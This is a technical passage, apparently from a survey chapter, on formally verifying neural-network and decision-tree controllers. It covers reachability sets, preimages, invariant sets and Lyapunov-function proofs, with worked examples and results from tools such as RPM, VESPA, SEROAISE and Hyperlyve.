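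For a nonlinear plant, the input error must also be converted into a state error. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this conversion for the approximation error of a trained network. If the next state changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of control input, an input error of $\varepsilon$ changes the next state by at most $L_f\,\varepsilon$, and standard methods for disturbed systems apply. For a controller that picks the action with the highest score, the proof has to cover both of the top two actions wherever their scores differ by less than their combined error bounds.

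In practice, sensor noise may matter far more than rounding. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) accounted for both in the proofs for 24 linear controllers for docking and pursuit manoeuvres, and all of them still held. Double-precision rounding changed none of the bounds in the first three digits, and single-precision rounding reduced none by more than 0.4 percent. For docking, the proofs tolerated measurement errors of only 2.5 to 4.8 percent of the permitted final deviation.

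These computer-checked proofs assume the rounding bound and do not show that the compiled program satisfies it. Software verifiers can in principle check the floating-point code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of these verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C. On average, they gave a correct verdict in 11 percent of cases and a wrong one in 3 percent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

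## Checking reachability and safety on the converted controller

A typical safety question about a closed loop is whether any permitted starting state leads to a forbidden one, such as a pole angle beyond 12 degrees, within a given number of steps. Simulation can test only individual starting states. With a converted controller, a program can compute the *reachable set*, which contains all states the closed loop can be in after $t$ steps from a given initial set, and check it for forbidden states.

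### Following a set forwards

On region $P_k$ with the law $u = C_kx + d_k$, a linear plant follows $x^+ = M_kx + m_k$, where $M_k = A + BC_k$ and $m_k = Bd_k$. If $S_t$ is the reachable set after $t$ steps, then

$$S_{t+1} = \bigcup_k \{M_kx + m_k : x \in S_t \cap P_k\}.$$

The program computes this in three steps:

1. Intersect each polyhedron in $S_t$ with each region by combining their inequalities, and use a linear program to discard empty intersections.
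2. Apply the region's closed-loop map to each remaining part.
3. Collect the images, which together form the exact reachable set one step later.

In the running example, the boundary at $10/7$ splits the initial set $[1, 2]$ in two. The left part follows $0.5x$ and becomes $[0.5, 5/7]$, and the right part follows $1.2x - 1$ and becomes $[5/7, 1.4]$. These intervals meet at $5/7$, so the reachable set after one step is $[0.5, 1.4]$. This set lies in the middle region because $1.4 < 10/7$, so the second step halves it to $[0.25, 0.7]$.

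Rounding errors widen each image. In half precision, the output error of network A is at most 0.011, which makes the set after one step $[0.489, 1.411]$. This set still lies in the middle region, and the set after two steps is about $[0.233, 0.717]$.

With several states, the program also needs the inequalities of each image. Suppose the part is $\{x : Hx \le h\}$ and $M_k$ is invertible. Substituting $x = M_k^{-1}(y - m_k)$ gives

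$$HM_k^{-1}y \le h + HM_k^{-1}m_k.$$

If $M_k$ is not invertible, Vincent and Schwager compute the image by projection, which eliminates variables from a system of inequalities but can produce many new inequalities. Storing the part of the *initial* set that follows a given path, along with the composed map, avoids projection. The initial states in $[10/7, 2]$ go through the right-hand region and then the middle one, so after two steps they are at $0.5(1.2x - 1) = 0.6x - 0.5$. A linear program over these initial states finds the largest value, 0.7 at $x = 2$. If 0.7 were forbidden, the solution would also give the starting state that leads to it.

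### Working backwards from a set

The opposite approach starts from a target set $\{y : Hy \le h\}$ and computes its *preimage*, the states that enter the set in one step. For region $P_k$, these are the states in $P_k$ with

$$HM_kx \le h - Hm_k.$$

To check safety, the program repeatedly takes preimages, starting from the forbidden set, which requires no inverse or projection. If neither the forbidden set nor any of the first $T$ preimages contains an initial state, the closed loop is safe for $T$ steps.

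Suppose all states with $x \ge 3$ are forbidden in the running example. In the right-hand region, the next state is forbidden if $1.2x - 1 \ge 3$, which requires $x \ge 10/3$. The middle law would require $x \ge 6$ and the left-hand law $x \ge 5/3$, but no state in either region meets its condition. Every state that enters the forbidden set in one step is therefore already forbidden. Further preimages add no new states, so one step is enough to prove that no state below 3 ever reaches the forbidden set.

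Vincent and Schwager measured how much time RPM saves by stopping at the first violation. They ran a backward search on four networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons, and must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Two of the networks violate this rule. RPM found a violating region in 0.01 seconds for each, while an exact method that works layer by layer took 6.66 and 5.45 seconds. For the two networks that obey the rule, RPM could not stop early and was slower, taking 19.7 and 31.9 seconds while the other method took 9.4 and 17.3. The test checks only single outputs of the network, so it does not prove that the aircraft stay apart.

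### How many region sequences occur

With $r$ regions, the boundaries can cut each set into up to $r$ parts at every step, so $T$ steps can produce up to $r^T$ parts, each with its own sequence of regions.

The running example stays far below this limit. A state in the middle region remains there. A state in the right-hand region either stays or moves to the middle, since $1.2x - 1$ is at least $5/7$ there, and the left-hand region behaves symmetrically. Each sequence therefore consists of zero or more steps in one outer region followed by any remaining steps in the middle, which gives $2T + 1$ sequences. For ten steps, there are 21 sequences out of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ conceivable ones.

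A closed loop that follows the tent map reaches the limit. Each of its two regions maps onto the whole interval $[0, 1]$, so either region can come next at every step, and all $2^T$ sequences of regions occur.

The oscillator model of Vincent and Schwager, with 248 regions for one step and 33,946 for ten, is closer to the first case. Each region of the ten-step network corresponds to one sequence of ten single-step activation patterns. The 248 regions would allow about $9 \times 10^{23}$ such sequences, but the number of regions grows only by a factor of 137. The rule of thumb for trained networks predicts a factor of $10^2 = 100$, because ten copies have ten times as many neurons and the model has two states. This example suggests that growth can be closer to polynomial than exponential in the number of steps, but the tent map shows that this is not guaranteed.

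A small initial set also helps because it crosses fewer boundaries. *Hybrid zonotopes* use binary variables to describe a union of sets without listing the sequences, but according to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the description grows with the number of undecided neurons over all steps.

### What simplifying the sets costs

If there are too many parts, a program can replace their union with one simpler set that contains it. A proof of safety for the larger set also covers the original union. But if the larger set contains a forbidden state, the closed loop may still never reach that state.

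Suppose the plant from the running example has a controller with only two actions, $u = 1$ for $x \le 0$ and $u = -1$ for $x > 0$. Starting from $[-0.1, 0.1]$, the state lies in either $[-1, -0.88]$ or $[0.88, 1]$ after one step, and within $0.2$ of zero after two. If the program replaces the two intervals with $[-1, 1]$, it adds states near zero, which the controller sends back to about $\pm 1$. The computed set after the second step is then $[-1, 1]$ again, so the program cannot prove the bound of $0.2$.

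The shape of the enclosing set matters too. Suppose the closed loop rotates a square by 45 degrees at each step, and the program encloses each image in an axis-parallel box before computing the next. The true set stays the same size, but each box is $\sqrt 2$ times as wide as the last, so after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, verify decision trees that test one state variable at a time, and compare boxes with *zonotopes*, which are centrally symmetric polytopes that remain zonotopes under any affine map. Such a test cuts a box exactly into two boxes, but the plant's dynamics need an enclosure. With zonotopes, an affine plant step is exact, but a cut generally leaves a shape that is not a zonotope. A converted ReLU controller has slanted boundaries, so boxes lose their main advantage, which is exact cuts. Polyhedra are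 exact for both operations but need more inequalities.

König and colleagues drop a set if another set with the same action contains it. This loses nothing, since every violation that starts in the smaller set also starts in the larger one. They train their trees directly with reinforcement learning and retrain them on states from which the proof failed. For CartPole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 out of 200, compared with ten in earlier work on tree policies. The exact second average is unknown because some runs ran out of memory. They could verify one controller with a nearly perfect average score for only 27 steps, but the pole does not necessarily fall at step 28, because the method over-approximates the dynamics.

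### Invariant sets and regions of attraction

An invariant set covers all the steps after the $T$ that a finite-horizon proof covers, because the closed loop never leaves the set once inside it. A program can find such a set by shrinking a larger set or growing a smaller one.

The program starts with the permitted states and repeatedly removes those whose next state lies outside the remaining set. When no more states need removing, the remaining set is the largest invariant subset. In the running example, $[-4, 4]$ is already invariant, because $1.2 \cdot 4 - 1 = 3.8$. Starting from $[-6, 6]$, the bound falls to $5.83$, then $5.69$, and approaches 5 without reaching it, so in exact arithmetic the procedure never ends. None of the intermediate sets is invariant.

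For regions of attraction, Vincent and Schwager grow a set from a small seed:

1. In each region, solve $(I - M_k)x = m_k$ for a fixed point, a state that the closed loop maps to itself, and check that it lies inside the region.
2. Keep the fixed point if all eigenvalues of $M_k$ have magnitude below 1, which makes it stable.
3. Compute a small invariant polyhedron around it from which the affine map converges, and scale it to fit inside the region.
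4. Take preimages of this seed repeatedly.

Every state in a preimage eventually enters the seed and then converges. Each intermediate set is therefore a valid region of attraction, so one can stop computing preimages at any time.

In the running example, the fixed points are $0$ and $\pm 5$. The outer two are unstable because the state's distance from them grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. The whole middle region can serve as the seed. Its first preimage is about $[-2.02, 2.02]$ and the next is about $[-2.52, 2.52]$. The distance between the upper edge and 5 shrinks by a factor of 1.2 each time, so it takes 33 preimages to come within 0.01 of the true limits.

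Vincent and Schwager applied these methods to three learned models:

| Model | Regions | Result | Steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 248 | region of attraction | 10 | 1 minute |
| Pendulum with free torque | 217 | control invariant set of 958 polyhedra | 61 | 10 hours |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 93,298 | two regions of attraction, 13,805 polyhedra in total | 51 | 44 hours for extraction alone |

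For the oscillator, RPM cut the computing time from 16 minutes to one by visiting only the 2,735 regions in and around the preimage. This works only if the preimage is connected, which is guaranteed when the closed-loop map is a *homeomorphism*, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. The map is a homeomorphism if, for each $j$ from 1 to $n$, the determinant of the upper-left $j \times j$ block of $M_k$ has the same nonzero sign in every region. The running example meets this condition because its slopes, 0.5 and 1.2, are both positive.

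The condition can fail with a stronger controller. If the controller clips $v = -1.5x$ instead, the middle slope becomes $-0.3$ while the outer slopes stay at 1.2. The preimage of $[-0.05, 0.05]$ then has three separate parts, one around zero and two near $\pm 0.83$. A search that starts at zero and stops at the edge of the preimage finds only the middle part. For a region of attraction, the result is still correct but smaller than it could be. In a backward search from forbidden states, the missing parts would be unsafe starting states left out of the proof.

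The pendulum model has no fixed controller. Its *control invariant* set contains the states from which some permitted torque can always keep the pendulum within the domain. The set has three separate parts. In the middle part, the motor is strong enough to keep the pendulum from swinging all the way down. In the outer two, it can hold the pendulum on one side of the lowest point but cannot swing it back up. The calculation took ten hours despite the small number of regions, probably in part because the program must eliminate the free torque by projection at every step.

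For the taxiing aircraft, Vincent and Schwager took preimages one step at a time, because chaining several copies of the network would have produced far more regions, and they merged the polyhedra after each step. They found two stable fixed points and an unstable one, so the modelled aircraft can settle in two states, although its controller is supposed to bring it to the centreline of the runway. Simulations from a few starting states could easily miss the second stable state.

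### Converted trees in a general-purpose solver

One can describe the whole trajectory in a formula and let a solver search for a violation, instead of computing sets. Chang and colleagues used this approach to test whether converted trees are easier to verify than the original networks. They gave both to the same solver, which combines logical reasoning with convex optimisation.

In MountainCar, the car starts at rest with a position between $-0.11$ and $-0.1$ and has to reach position 0.5 within $T$ steps. In CartPole, the cart position and the pole angle start between $-0.1$ and 0, and the pole has to be within 12 degrees of upright at step $T$. The CartPole condition is weaker than ordinary safety because it allows larger angles at earlier steps.

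The *one-shot* check writes $T$ copies of the plant and the controller into a single formula. A solution of the formula is a trajectory that misses the goal, so the controller passes if no solution exists. For MountainCar, the check finished within the limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) for up to 38 steps with the network (one hidden neuron) and up to 64 steps with the tree (three leaves). For CartPole, no controller could be checked beyond ten steps within the limit, which is a fifth of a second at the usual 50 steps per second.

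The tree's formula is shorter because it has no variables for hidden neurons, but it still needs one copy of the controller for each of the 64 steps. With three leaves, that allows $3^{64} \approx 3 \times 10^{30}$ sequences, and the solver has to rule out all those that could miss the goal.

The *step-by-step* check computes a rectangle that contains all states reachable after one or two steps, then starts again from that rectangle. It could cover 200 steps for MountainCar and 25 for CartPole, but the rectangles also include states that the closed loop cannot reach. The trees sped up this check by up to 21 times for MountainCar and 2 times for CartPole, and the speed-ups grew with the number of layers.

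These figures compare two encodings in one in-house solver. Chang and colleagues left a comparison with leading network verifiers, which use specialised methods to bound neurons, to future work. Their networks were also small. The MountainCar network for the step-by-step check had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the CartPole networks had one or two layers of 8. The experiments show that conversion can help a general-purpose solver with controllers of this size, but they do not show that it beats the best way of verifying the original network.

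*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) gives a similar reason for preferring controllers defined on a finite partition of their inputs: the verifier does not have to bound neuron activations over continuous sets. This helps most when the partition is small from the start, but a converted network's partition can have millions of regions.

### Nonlinear plants and continuous time

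With a nonlinear plant, the image of a polyhedron usually has curved sides, so the program has to enclose it in a simpler set even if the controller's laws are exact. MountainCar's dynamics, for example, contain a cosine. Where the cosine is concave, Chang and colleagues bound it from below by the line through its values at the two ends of an interval and from above by the tangent at the midpoint. On an interval centred at zero, the two lines are 0.031 apart at width 0.5 and 0.008 apart at width 0.25. Halving the width thus reduces the error to about a quarter, but halving it for all $n$ state variables multiplies the number of sets by $2^n$.

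In continuous time, a violation can occur between two samples. A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between. For a linear plant, one can compute the exact map from one sampling instant to the next, so the forward procedure remains exact at those instants. But a quadrotor could leave its safety corridor after one sample and return before the next. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to motivate a method that covers the whole interval.

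For each control period, the method passes the current set through the tree and splits it wherever a test can have both outcomes. For each part and its action, it then computes two enclosures. One contains all states during the period and must avoid the forbidden states. The other contains the states at the end of the period and is the starting set for the next one. The enclosures are *Taylor models*, which are polynomials with an interval that bounds the error. For instance, $x^2 - x + 1$ with an error of $\pm 0.5$ describes all values within 0.5 of that polynomial.

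Splitting causes most of the error, because the method replaces the curved set with boxes before continuing. No split is needed if all the leaves a set can reach have the same action. In the worst case, a tree with $\ell$ leaves still produces $\ell^T$ sets over $T$ periods. Schilling and colleagues found that the running time depends mainly on how often a reachable set lies across a decision boundary, and less on the size of the tree.

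They also prove that no method can avoid the difficulty in general. Even if the state changes at the rate the controller chooses, deciding whether a tree always reaches its goal safely in a limited number of periods is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. With no limit on the number of periods, the problem is undecidable, because such a system can simulate any computer program.

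Some systems still allow proofs that hold for unlimited time. If all states reachable at the start of a period lie within sets that the method has already explored, no new states can appear later. Schilling and colleagues used this test to prove that a CartPole tree with five nodes keeps the pole within 0.06 radians of upright forever. They also proved that a MountainCar tree with nine nodes always reaches the goal within 132 steps. They report a time of 7 seconds for this proof in their table and 16 in their text, both far below the time limit that the one-shot check exceeded at 65 steps. This comparison is rough because the trees and starting positions differ. A general-purpose tool for systems that switch between modes completed only four of the 25 CartPole periods before it got stuck at the first split.

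The largest tree, for a quadrotor with six states, had 177 nodes. Verifying it took 84 seconds according to the paper's table and 6.5 minutes according to its text. An earlier proof for the neural network that the tree imitates divided the initial states into 16 subsets and took between 10 and 59 minutes for each. The tree was trained on 500 samples of the network's behaviour, so the proof for the tree does not apply to the network.

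An exactly converted tree would remove that gap, but this implementation cannot process one. It accepts only tests of a single state variable and a constant action at each leaf, while a converted tree has tests that combine several variables and, for continuous outputs, affine laws at the leaves. An affine law is easy to insert into a Taylor model, but it is harder to cut the model along a slanted boundary without losing much precision. For future work, Schilling and colleagues suggest set representations that can be split exactly. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) avoids the cuts by keeping the original network and enclosing its output between linear bounds at each sampling instant. Conversion removes the error in these bounds, but the program then has to split the reachable set at every region boundary the set crosses.

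If the controller acts continuously instead of at sampling instants, a trajectory can cross region boundaries at any moment, and one-step preimages no longer apply. For bounded regions with continuous piecewise-affine dynamics, Samanipour and Poonawala (2025), in *SEROAISE*, look for an invariant set of the form $h(x) \ge 0$, where $h$ is continuous and affine on each region. As with the barrier functions of Zhang and colleagues, only the boundary $h(x) = 0$ needs checking, and $h$ must not decrease there. Suppose network A continuously controls the plant $\dot x = 0.2x + u$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state. The rate is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ at $x = 4$ and $0.2$ at $x = -4$, so the state moves inwards at both ends and the interval $[-4, 4]$ is invariant. Samanipour and Poonawala enlarge the invariant set at the parts of its boundary where the motion is strictly inwards. They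 then search for a Lyapunov function only within that set, because some states outside it may not converge.

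## Proving stability with Lyapunov functions over the regions

Following sets of states shows where the closed loop goes within a number of steps, but the number of polyhedra can grow with every step. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ avoids this growth because its conditions concern only one step at a time:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x^+) < V(x) \quad \text{for } x \ne 0.$$

Suppose $V$ and the closed loop are continuous and the conditions hold on a bounded *sublevel set*, the set of all states with $V(x) \le c$. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because $V$ would have to increase, and it converges to the equilibrium. The set is therefore part of the region of attraction.

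In the running example, $V = x^2$ is enough. In the middle region $x^+ = 0.5x$, so $V$ falls to a quarter of its value. For $x \ge 10/7$ the change is

$$(1.2x - 1)^2 - x^2 = 0.44x^2 - 2.4x + 1 = 0.44\,(x - \tfrac{5}{11})(x - 5),$$

which is negative between $5/11$ and $5$. $V$ therefore falls at every state from $10/7$ up to, but not including, 5. The left-hand region behaves symmetrically. Every interval $[-c, c]$ with $c < 5$ is thus part of the region of attraction. The two ends, $\pm 5$, are the unstable fixed points found in the previous section, so the region of attraction is exactly $-5 < x < 5$. The preimage calculation there only approached these limits.

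### What to check first

The origin has to be an equilibrium, so $m_k$ must be zero in every region that contains it. Training rarely achieves this exactly. If the output bias of network A were $-0.999$ instead of $-1$, the middle law would be $u = -0.7x + 0.001$ and the state would settle at $0.002$. One can correct the bias or move the origin of the coordinates to the true fixed point. A controller that chooses between a few actions often has no equilibrium, and one can then prove only that the state ends up in a small set. Samanipour and Poonawala, in *Stability analysis and controller synthesis using single-hidden-layer ReLU neural networks*, prove this by adding the set's boundaries to the partition and dropping the decrease condition inside the set.

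The next check is which regions touch the origin. If the origin lies inside a single region, as in network A, and all eigenvalues of that region's $M_k$ have magnitude below 1, the equilibrium is locally stable. $V$ is then needed only to show how far the region of attraction extends. If several regions meet at the origin, their eigenvalues are not enough. Take the plant and one-neuron controller

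$$x^+ = \begin{pmatrix} -0.3 & 1 \\ -0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix} x + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} u, \qquad u = -1.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1).$$

In both regions, the eigenvalues of $M_k$ have magnitude $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. Yet the state moves from $(1, 0.384)$ to $(-1.216, -0.9)$, then to $(-0.535, 1.094)$, and then to $(1.255, 0.482)$. The last state is 1.255 times the first, so the state grows by this factor every three steps and the closed loop diverges.

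Finally, one should find out which transitions can occur. A transition from region $i$ to region $j$ is possible if some state in $P_i$ has its next state in $P_j$, which an LP can check. Network A has nine pairs of regions but only five possible transitions, as its region sequences showed. The same LPs show whether any step leaves the domain, where $V$ is undefined if it was computed only for the domain. No step from the invariant interval $[-4, 4]$ leaves it.

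### One quadratic function for all regions

The simplest candidate is $V(x) = x^\top Q x$ with a positive definite matrix $Q$. If every $m_k$ is zero, it is sufficient that

$$M_k^\top Q M_k - Q \prec 0 \quad \text{for every region } k,$$

where $\prec 0$ means negative definite. These are *linear matrix inequalities*, and a semidefinite program, a convex generalisation of an LP, can search for $Q$. The inequalities ignore where each law applies, so a solution proves stability even if the laws alternated in an arbitrary order.

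García Soto and Prabhakar prove stability this way for their example with two states and two inputs. They observe that every closed-loop matrix has a norm below 1, so each step shortens the state vector and $Q$ can be the identity matrix. Their published weights give norms of about 0.21, 0.56, 0.64, 0.80 and 0.82 in the five regions with an interior. The distance to the origin therefore shrinks by at least 17 percent per step from any starting state. The surplus entries in their list of eight regions do not affect the proof, because they only repeat a law already in the list.

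This example is easy, however, because the plant would converge without a controller. The norm of 0.82 belongs to the region where the controller outputs zero. The proof therefore shows that the network does not destabilise a stable plant, but most applications require more. An earlier master's thesis, *On the Piecewise Affine Representation of Neural Networks* (2019), also converted a small network and used a Lyapunov method for piecewise-affine systems to obtain stability results for a simple system.

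The approach fails for every unstable plant whose controller saturates. In the saturated regions $C_k = 0$, so $M_k = A$, and no $Q$ satisfies the inequality if $A$ has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 or more. In the running example, the inequality for the outer regions would require $1.44 < 1$. But $V = x^2$ still decreases there up to $|x| = 5$, so the inequality must be restricted to states in the region.

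### One quadratic function per region

In 1998 Johansson and Rantzer published a method for computing *piecewise quadratic* Lyapunov functions, which can have a different quadratic function in each region. To include the constant terms, append a 1 to the state, $\bar x = (x, 1)$, and let $V(x) = \bar x^\top \bar Q_i \bar x$ on region $P_i = \{x : E_i x + e_i \ge 0\}$. With

$$\bar M_i = \begin{pmatrix} M_i & m_i \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar E_i = \begin{pmatrix} E_i & e_i \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar E_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix} \bar E_i \\ \bar E_j \bar M_i \end{pmatrix},$$

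the next state is $\bar M_i \bar x$, and $\bar E_{ij}\bar x \ge 0$ holds exactly for the states in $P_i$ whose next state is in $P_j$. In discrete time, the condition for this transition is

$$\bar M_i^\top \bar Q_j \bar M_i - \bar Q_i + \bar E_{ij}^\top U_{ij} \bar E_{ij} \prec 0,$$

where $U_{ij}$ is a symmetric matrix of unknown multipliers, none of them negative. For a state that makes the transition, every entry of $\bar E_{ij}\bar x$ is non-negative, so the third term adds a non-negative amount. Since the total is still negative, $V$ must fall. For other states the third term can be negative, and the condition then allows $V$ to rise. A similar inequality with its own multipliers ensures that $V$ is positive on each region.

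Take the right-hand region of the running example on the domain $[-4, 4]$, with $V = x^2$ everywhere. The inequalities $x - 10/7 \ge 0$ and $4 - x \ge 0$ describe the region. Since $V$ is the same function in all regions, the inequalities for the next state are unnecessary. With 0.25 in the two off-diagonal entries of $U$ and zeros on the diagonal, the added term is $0.5\,(x - 10/7)(4 - x)$, and the condition becomes

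$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.44 & -1.2 \\ -1.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 1.357 \\ 1.357 & -2.857 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.06 & 0.157 \\ 0.157 & -1.857 \end{pmatrix} \prec 0.$$

The first matrix alone is not negative definite, because of the entry 0.44, but the sum is.

Regions that touch the origin need a different form because $V(x)$ and $V(x^+)$ are both zero at $x = 0$, so the strict inequality cannot hold for $\bar x = (0, 1)$. For transitions between two such regions, the condition omits the appended 1, uses $V = x^\top Q_i x$, and keeps only the inequalities whose boundaries pass through the origin.

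The multipliers make the condition sufficient but not necessary. Samanipour and Poonawala point out that a piecewise quadratic function can decrease on every region even when no multipliers satisfy the condition. Their method uses piecewise-affine functions, for which the corresponding condition is both sufficient and necessary.

### Piecewise-affine functions and linear programs

If $V(x) = p_i^\top x + q_i$ on each region, its change over a step is affine on each transition set, so we can find the largest change with an LP or by checking the corners. For the running example, $V = |x|$ works. In the right-hand region, $V$ changes by $1.2x - 1 - x = 0.2x - 1$, which is $-0.71$ at $x = 10/7$ and $-0.2$ at $x = 4$, so it is negative in between.

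This $V$ has a boundary at $x = 0$. Network A has no boundary there, but network B had one that merging removed as redundant. $V$ needs the boundary because an affine function that is zero at an interior point of a region is either zero throughout the region or negative on one side of that point. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that, for any number of states, the origin must be a corner of the partition. At least $n$ boundaries must therefore pass through it, so the partition of a piecewise-affine Lyapunov function often has the degenerate corners that cause trouble during extraction.

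The condition also extends to plants with uncertain dynamics. *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction* (2026) requires $V$ to decrease along every motion consistent with measured data. Since $V$ is affine on each cell, only the corners of the set of possible motions need checking. The same check can cover the error bound of a merged or rounded controller.

The main drawback of piecewise-affine Lyapunov functions is the number of pieces they can need. Suppose the closed loop rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10 percent at every step. The function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ proves stability with a single piece. The function $\max(|x_1|, |x_2|)$, which has four pieces and square level sets, fails because it rises from 1 to 1.27 when the state $(1, 1)$ moves to $(0, 1.27)$. A function with eight pieces and regular octagonal level sets works, because the rotation maps each octagon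 onto itself before the shrinking. If the state shrinks by only 1 percent per step and the angle is arbitrary, a regular polygon with 23 sides is enough. In higher dimensions, approximating a round level set with flat faces requires many more pieces.

### How many inequalities there are

If each of the $r$ regions has its own Lyapunov function, a discrete-time proof has up to $r^2$ decrease conditions, one for each ordered pair of regions. The four-input controller from the run-time comparison has 42,243 regions, which gives about 1.8 billion pairs. Finding the possible transitions with one LP per pair, at a millisecond each, would take about three weeks on one processor. Comparing axis-parallel boxes around the regions and their images can rule out many pairs without an LP.

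Checking a given $V$ is still manageable because the conditions are independent and can be checked in parallel. Searching for $V$ is much harder because each unknown $\bar Q_i$ appears in the conditions for all transitions into and out of region $i$, so one program has to solve them together. If each region has eight inequalities, a matrix $U_{ij}$ has $16 \cdot 17/2 = 136$ unknown entries. With ten possible transitions per region, the multipliers alone add 57 million unknowns. General-purpose semidefinite solvers cannot handle a problem this large. Samanipour and Poonawala cite Treadway and Gillespie (2021) as reporting that designing controllers with piecewise quadratic functions may be impractical beyond a small number of regions.

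A continuous-time proof needs only one decrease condition per region, since a trajectory cannot jump to a distant region. If region $i$ has the dynamics $\dot x = A_i x + a_i$, the condition for a piecewise-affine $V$ is

$$p_i^\top (A_i x + a_i) < 0 \quad \text{for all } x \ne 0 \text{ in the region.}$$

In continuous time, however, neighbouring pieces of $V$ must have equal values on their shared facet, whereas in discrete time $V$ may jump there. The largest published region-based stability proofs described below all use continuous time.

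### Searching for the function automatically

Samanipour and Poonawala search for a $V$ that is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The neurons of $V$ and of the closed-loop dynamics together define a partition, and both functions are affine on each of its regions. With the hidden neurons fixed, the unknowns are the output weights of $V$, which determine every $p_i$ and $q_i$.

Each condition has to hold at infinitely many states, and *Farkas' lemma* replaces it with a finite number of equations and inequalities. On a non-empty region $Ex + e \ge 0$, the inequality $g^\top x + h \le 0$ holds everywhere exactly when there are multipliers $v \ge 0$ with

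$$E^\top v = -g \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^\top v \le -h.$$

Such multipliers guarantee that the change is nonpositive on the region, because they give $g^\top x + h \le -v^\top(Ex + e) \le 0$. For the change $0.2x - 1$ on $[10/7, 4]$, the multipliers are 0 for the inequality $x - 10/7 \ge 0$ and 0.2 for $4 - x \ge 0$. They give $E^\top v = -0.2$ and $e^\top v = 0.8 \le 1$. These conditions do not involve the state and are jointly linear in the output weights and the multipliers, so a convex program can find both at once without the binary variables of a mixed-integer program.

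The program also contains slack variables, which measure how much the decrease conditions fail. If all slacks are zero, $V$ proves stability. Otherwise, the algorithm adds neurons whose hyperplanes are meant to split the failing regions, and solves the program again. In five examples with up to four states, it ended with 160 to 926 regions, and the reported computation times ranged from 1 to 208 seconds. Samanipour and Poonawala write that the method can handle hundreds of regions but not thousands, and that some explicit MPC laws were too large for it.

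One of the five examples is an MPC law for a plant that the controller samples every 0.01 seconds. The stability proof is for the same law acting continuously, so it does not by itself show that the sampled controller is stable. For example, the law $u = -kx$ stabilizes the plant $\dot x = u$ in continuous time for every $k > 0$. But if the controller holds $u$ constant for $h$ seconds at a time, each step multiplies the state by $1 - kh$, and the state diverges when $kh > 2$.

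SEROAISE (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2025) automates the refinement further. It first computes an invariant set, then uses an LP to search for $V$ within that set and check that $V$ decreases at the corners of each cell. The LP does not have to require $V > 0$, because every trajectory stays in the bounded set, so if $V$ decreases everywhere except at the origin, the state must converge to the origin. The method splits cells with nonzero slack until every slack is zero.

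For a cart-pole with four states, refinement increased the number of cells from 183 to 45,896 and took 4,178 seconds. Most of these cells have little to do with the difficulty of the control problem. They come from the 15-neuron network that Samanipour and Poonawala trained to model the closed loop, and from the affine pieces of $V$. The example uses linearised dynamics, a linear controller with an input limit of 60, and a domain where no state variable exceeds 1 in magnitude. With the published gains, the control input never exceeds 48.5 on this domain, so the limit never applies and the original closed loop is linear and stable. A single quadratic function could prove this, though perhaps with a smaller region of attraction.

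### Larger partitions and nonlinear plants

Hyperlyve, Yarbrough and colleagues' extraction tool, also trains and checks Lyapunov functions for nonlinear plants in continuous time. It extracts the regions of a ReLU network $V$, but the controller can be of another type, such as a tanh network. The gradient of $V$ is constant on each region, so only the plant and its controller remain nonlinear in the decrease condition. The tool computes an upper bound on the time derivative of $V$ and subdivides the region until the bound is negative or it finds a state where the condition fails. It checks positivity by evaluating $V$ at the corners of the regions.

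States that violate a condition become new training data, and training and checking alternate until no violations remain. During training, Yarbrough and colleagues keep the first-layer biases at zero so that the origin stays a corner, and they shift the output bias so that $V(0) = 0$.

| Method | System | States | Regions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEROAISE | Pendulum | 2 | 2,922 | 157 |
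| SEROAISE | Cart-pole | 4 | 45,896 | 4,178 |
| Hyperlyve | Lorenz system | 3 | 10,868 | 43 |
| Hyperlyve | Two-link robot arm, neural controller | 4 | 3,010 | 3,194 |
| Hyperlyve | Epidemic model | 10 | 107 | 77 |

The Hyperlyve times average only the runs that found a valid $V$, so they do not show how often the search failed. The robot arm took far longer than the Lorenz system despite having fewer than a third as many regions, probably because its dynamics and its controller of four 64-neuron layers are much harder to bound. For a converted controller in discrete time, the region count would matter more, because every transition between regions would need its own check.

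Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking the positivity of $V$ from its weights alone is co-NP-complete. Once the corners of all regions are known, the check takes only polynomial time, so the hard part is extracting the regions.

Two limits apply to these proofs. Hyperlyve leaves out the states within $10^{-6}$ of the origin in every coordinate, because rounding makes the sign of the decrease unreliable there. Convergence to the equilibrium itself then needs a separate local argument. The second limit concerns the size of the region of attraction. Yarbrough and colleagues describe the whole box in which they check $V$ as certified, but a trajectory can leave a box while $V$ is falling. One of their test systems is

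$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2$$

on the box $[-10, 10]^2$. From $(10, 10)$, $x_1$ rises to about 8,100 before it returns to zero, so the trajectory spends most of its excursion where nobody has checked $V$. The conditions on the box prove convergence only for sublevel sets of $V$ that fit inside it.

### When the search finds no function

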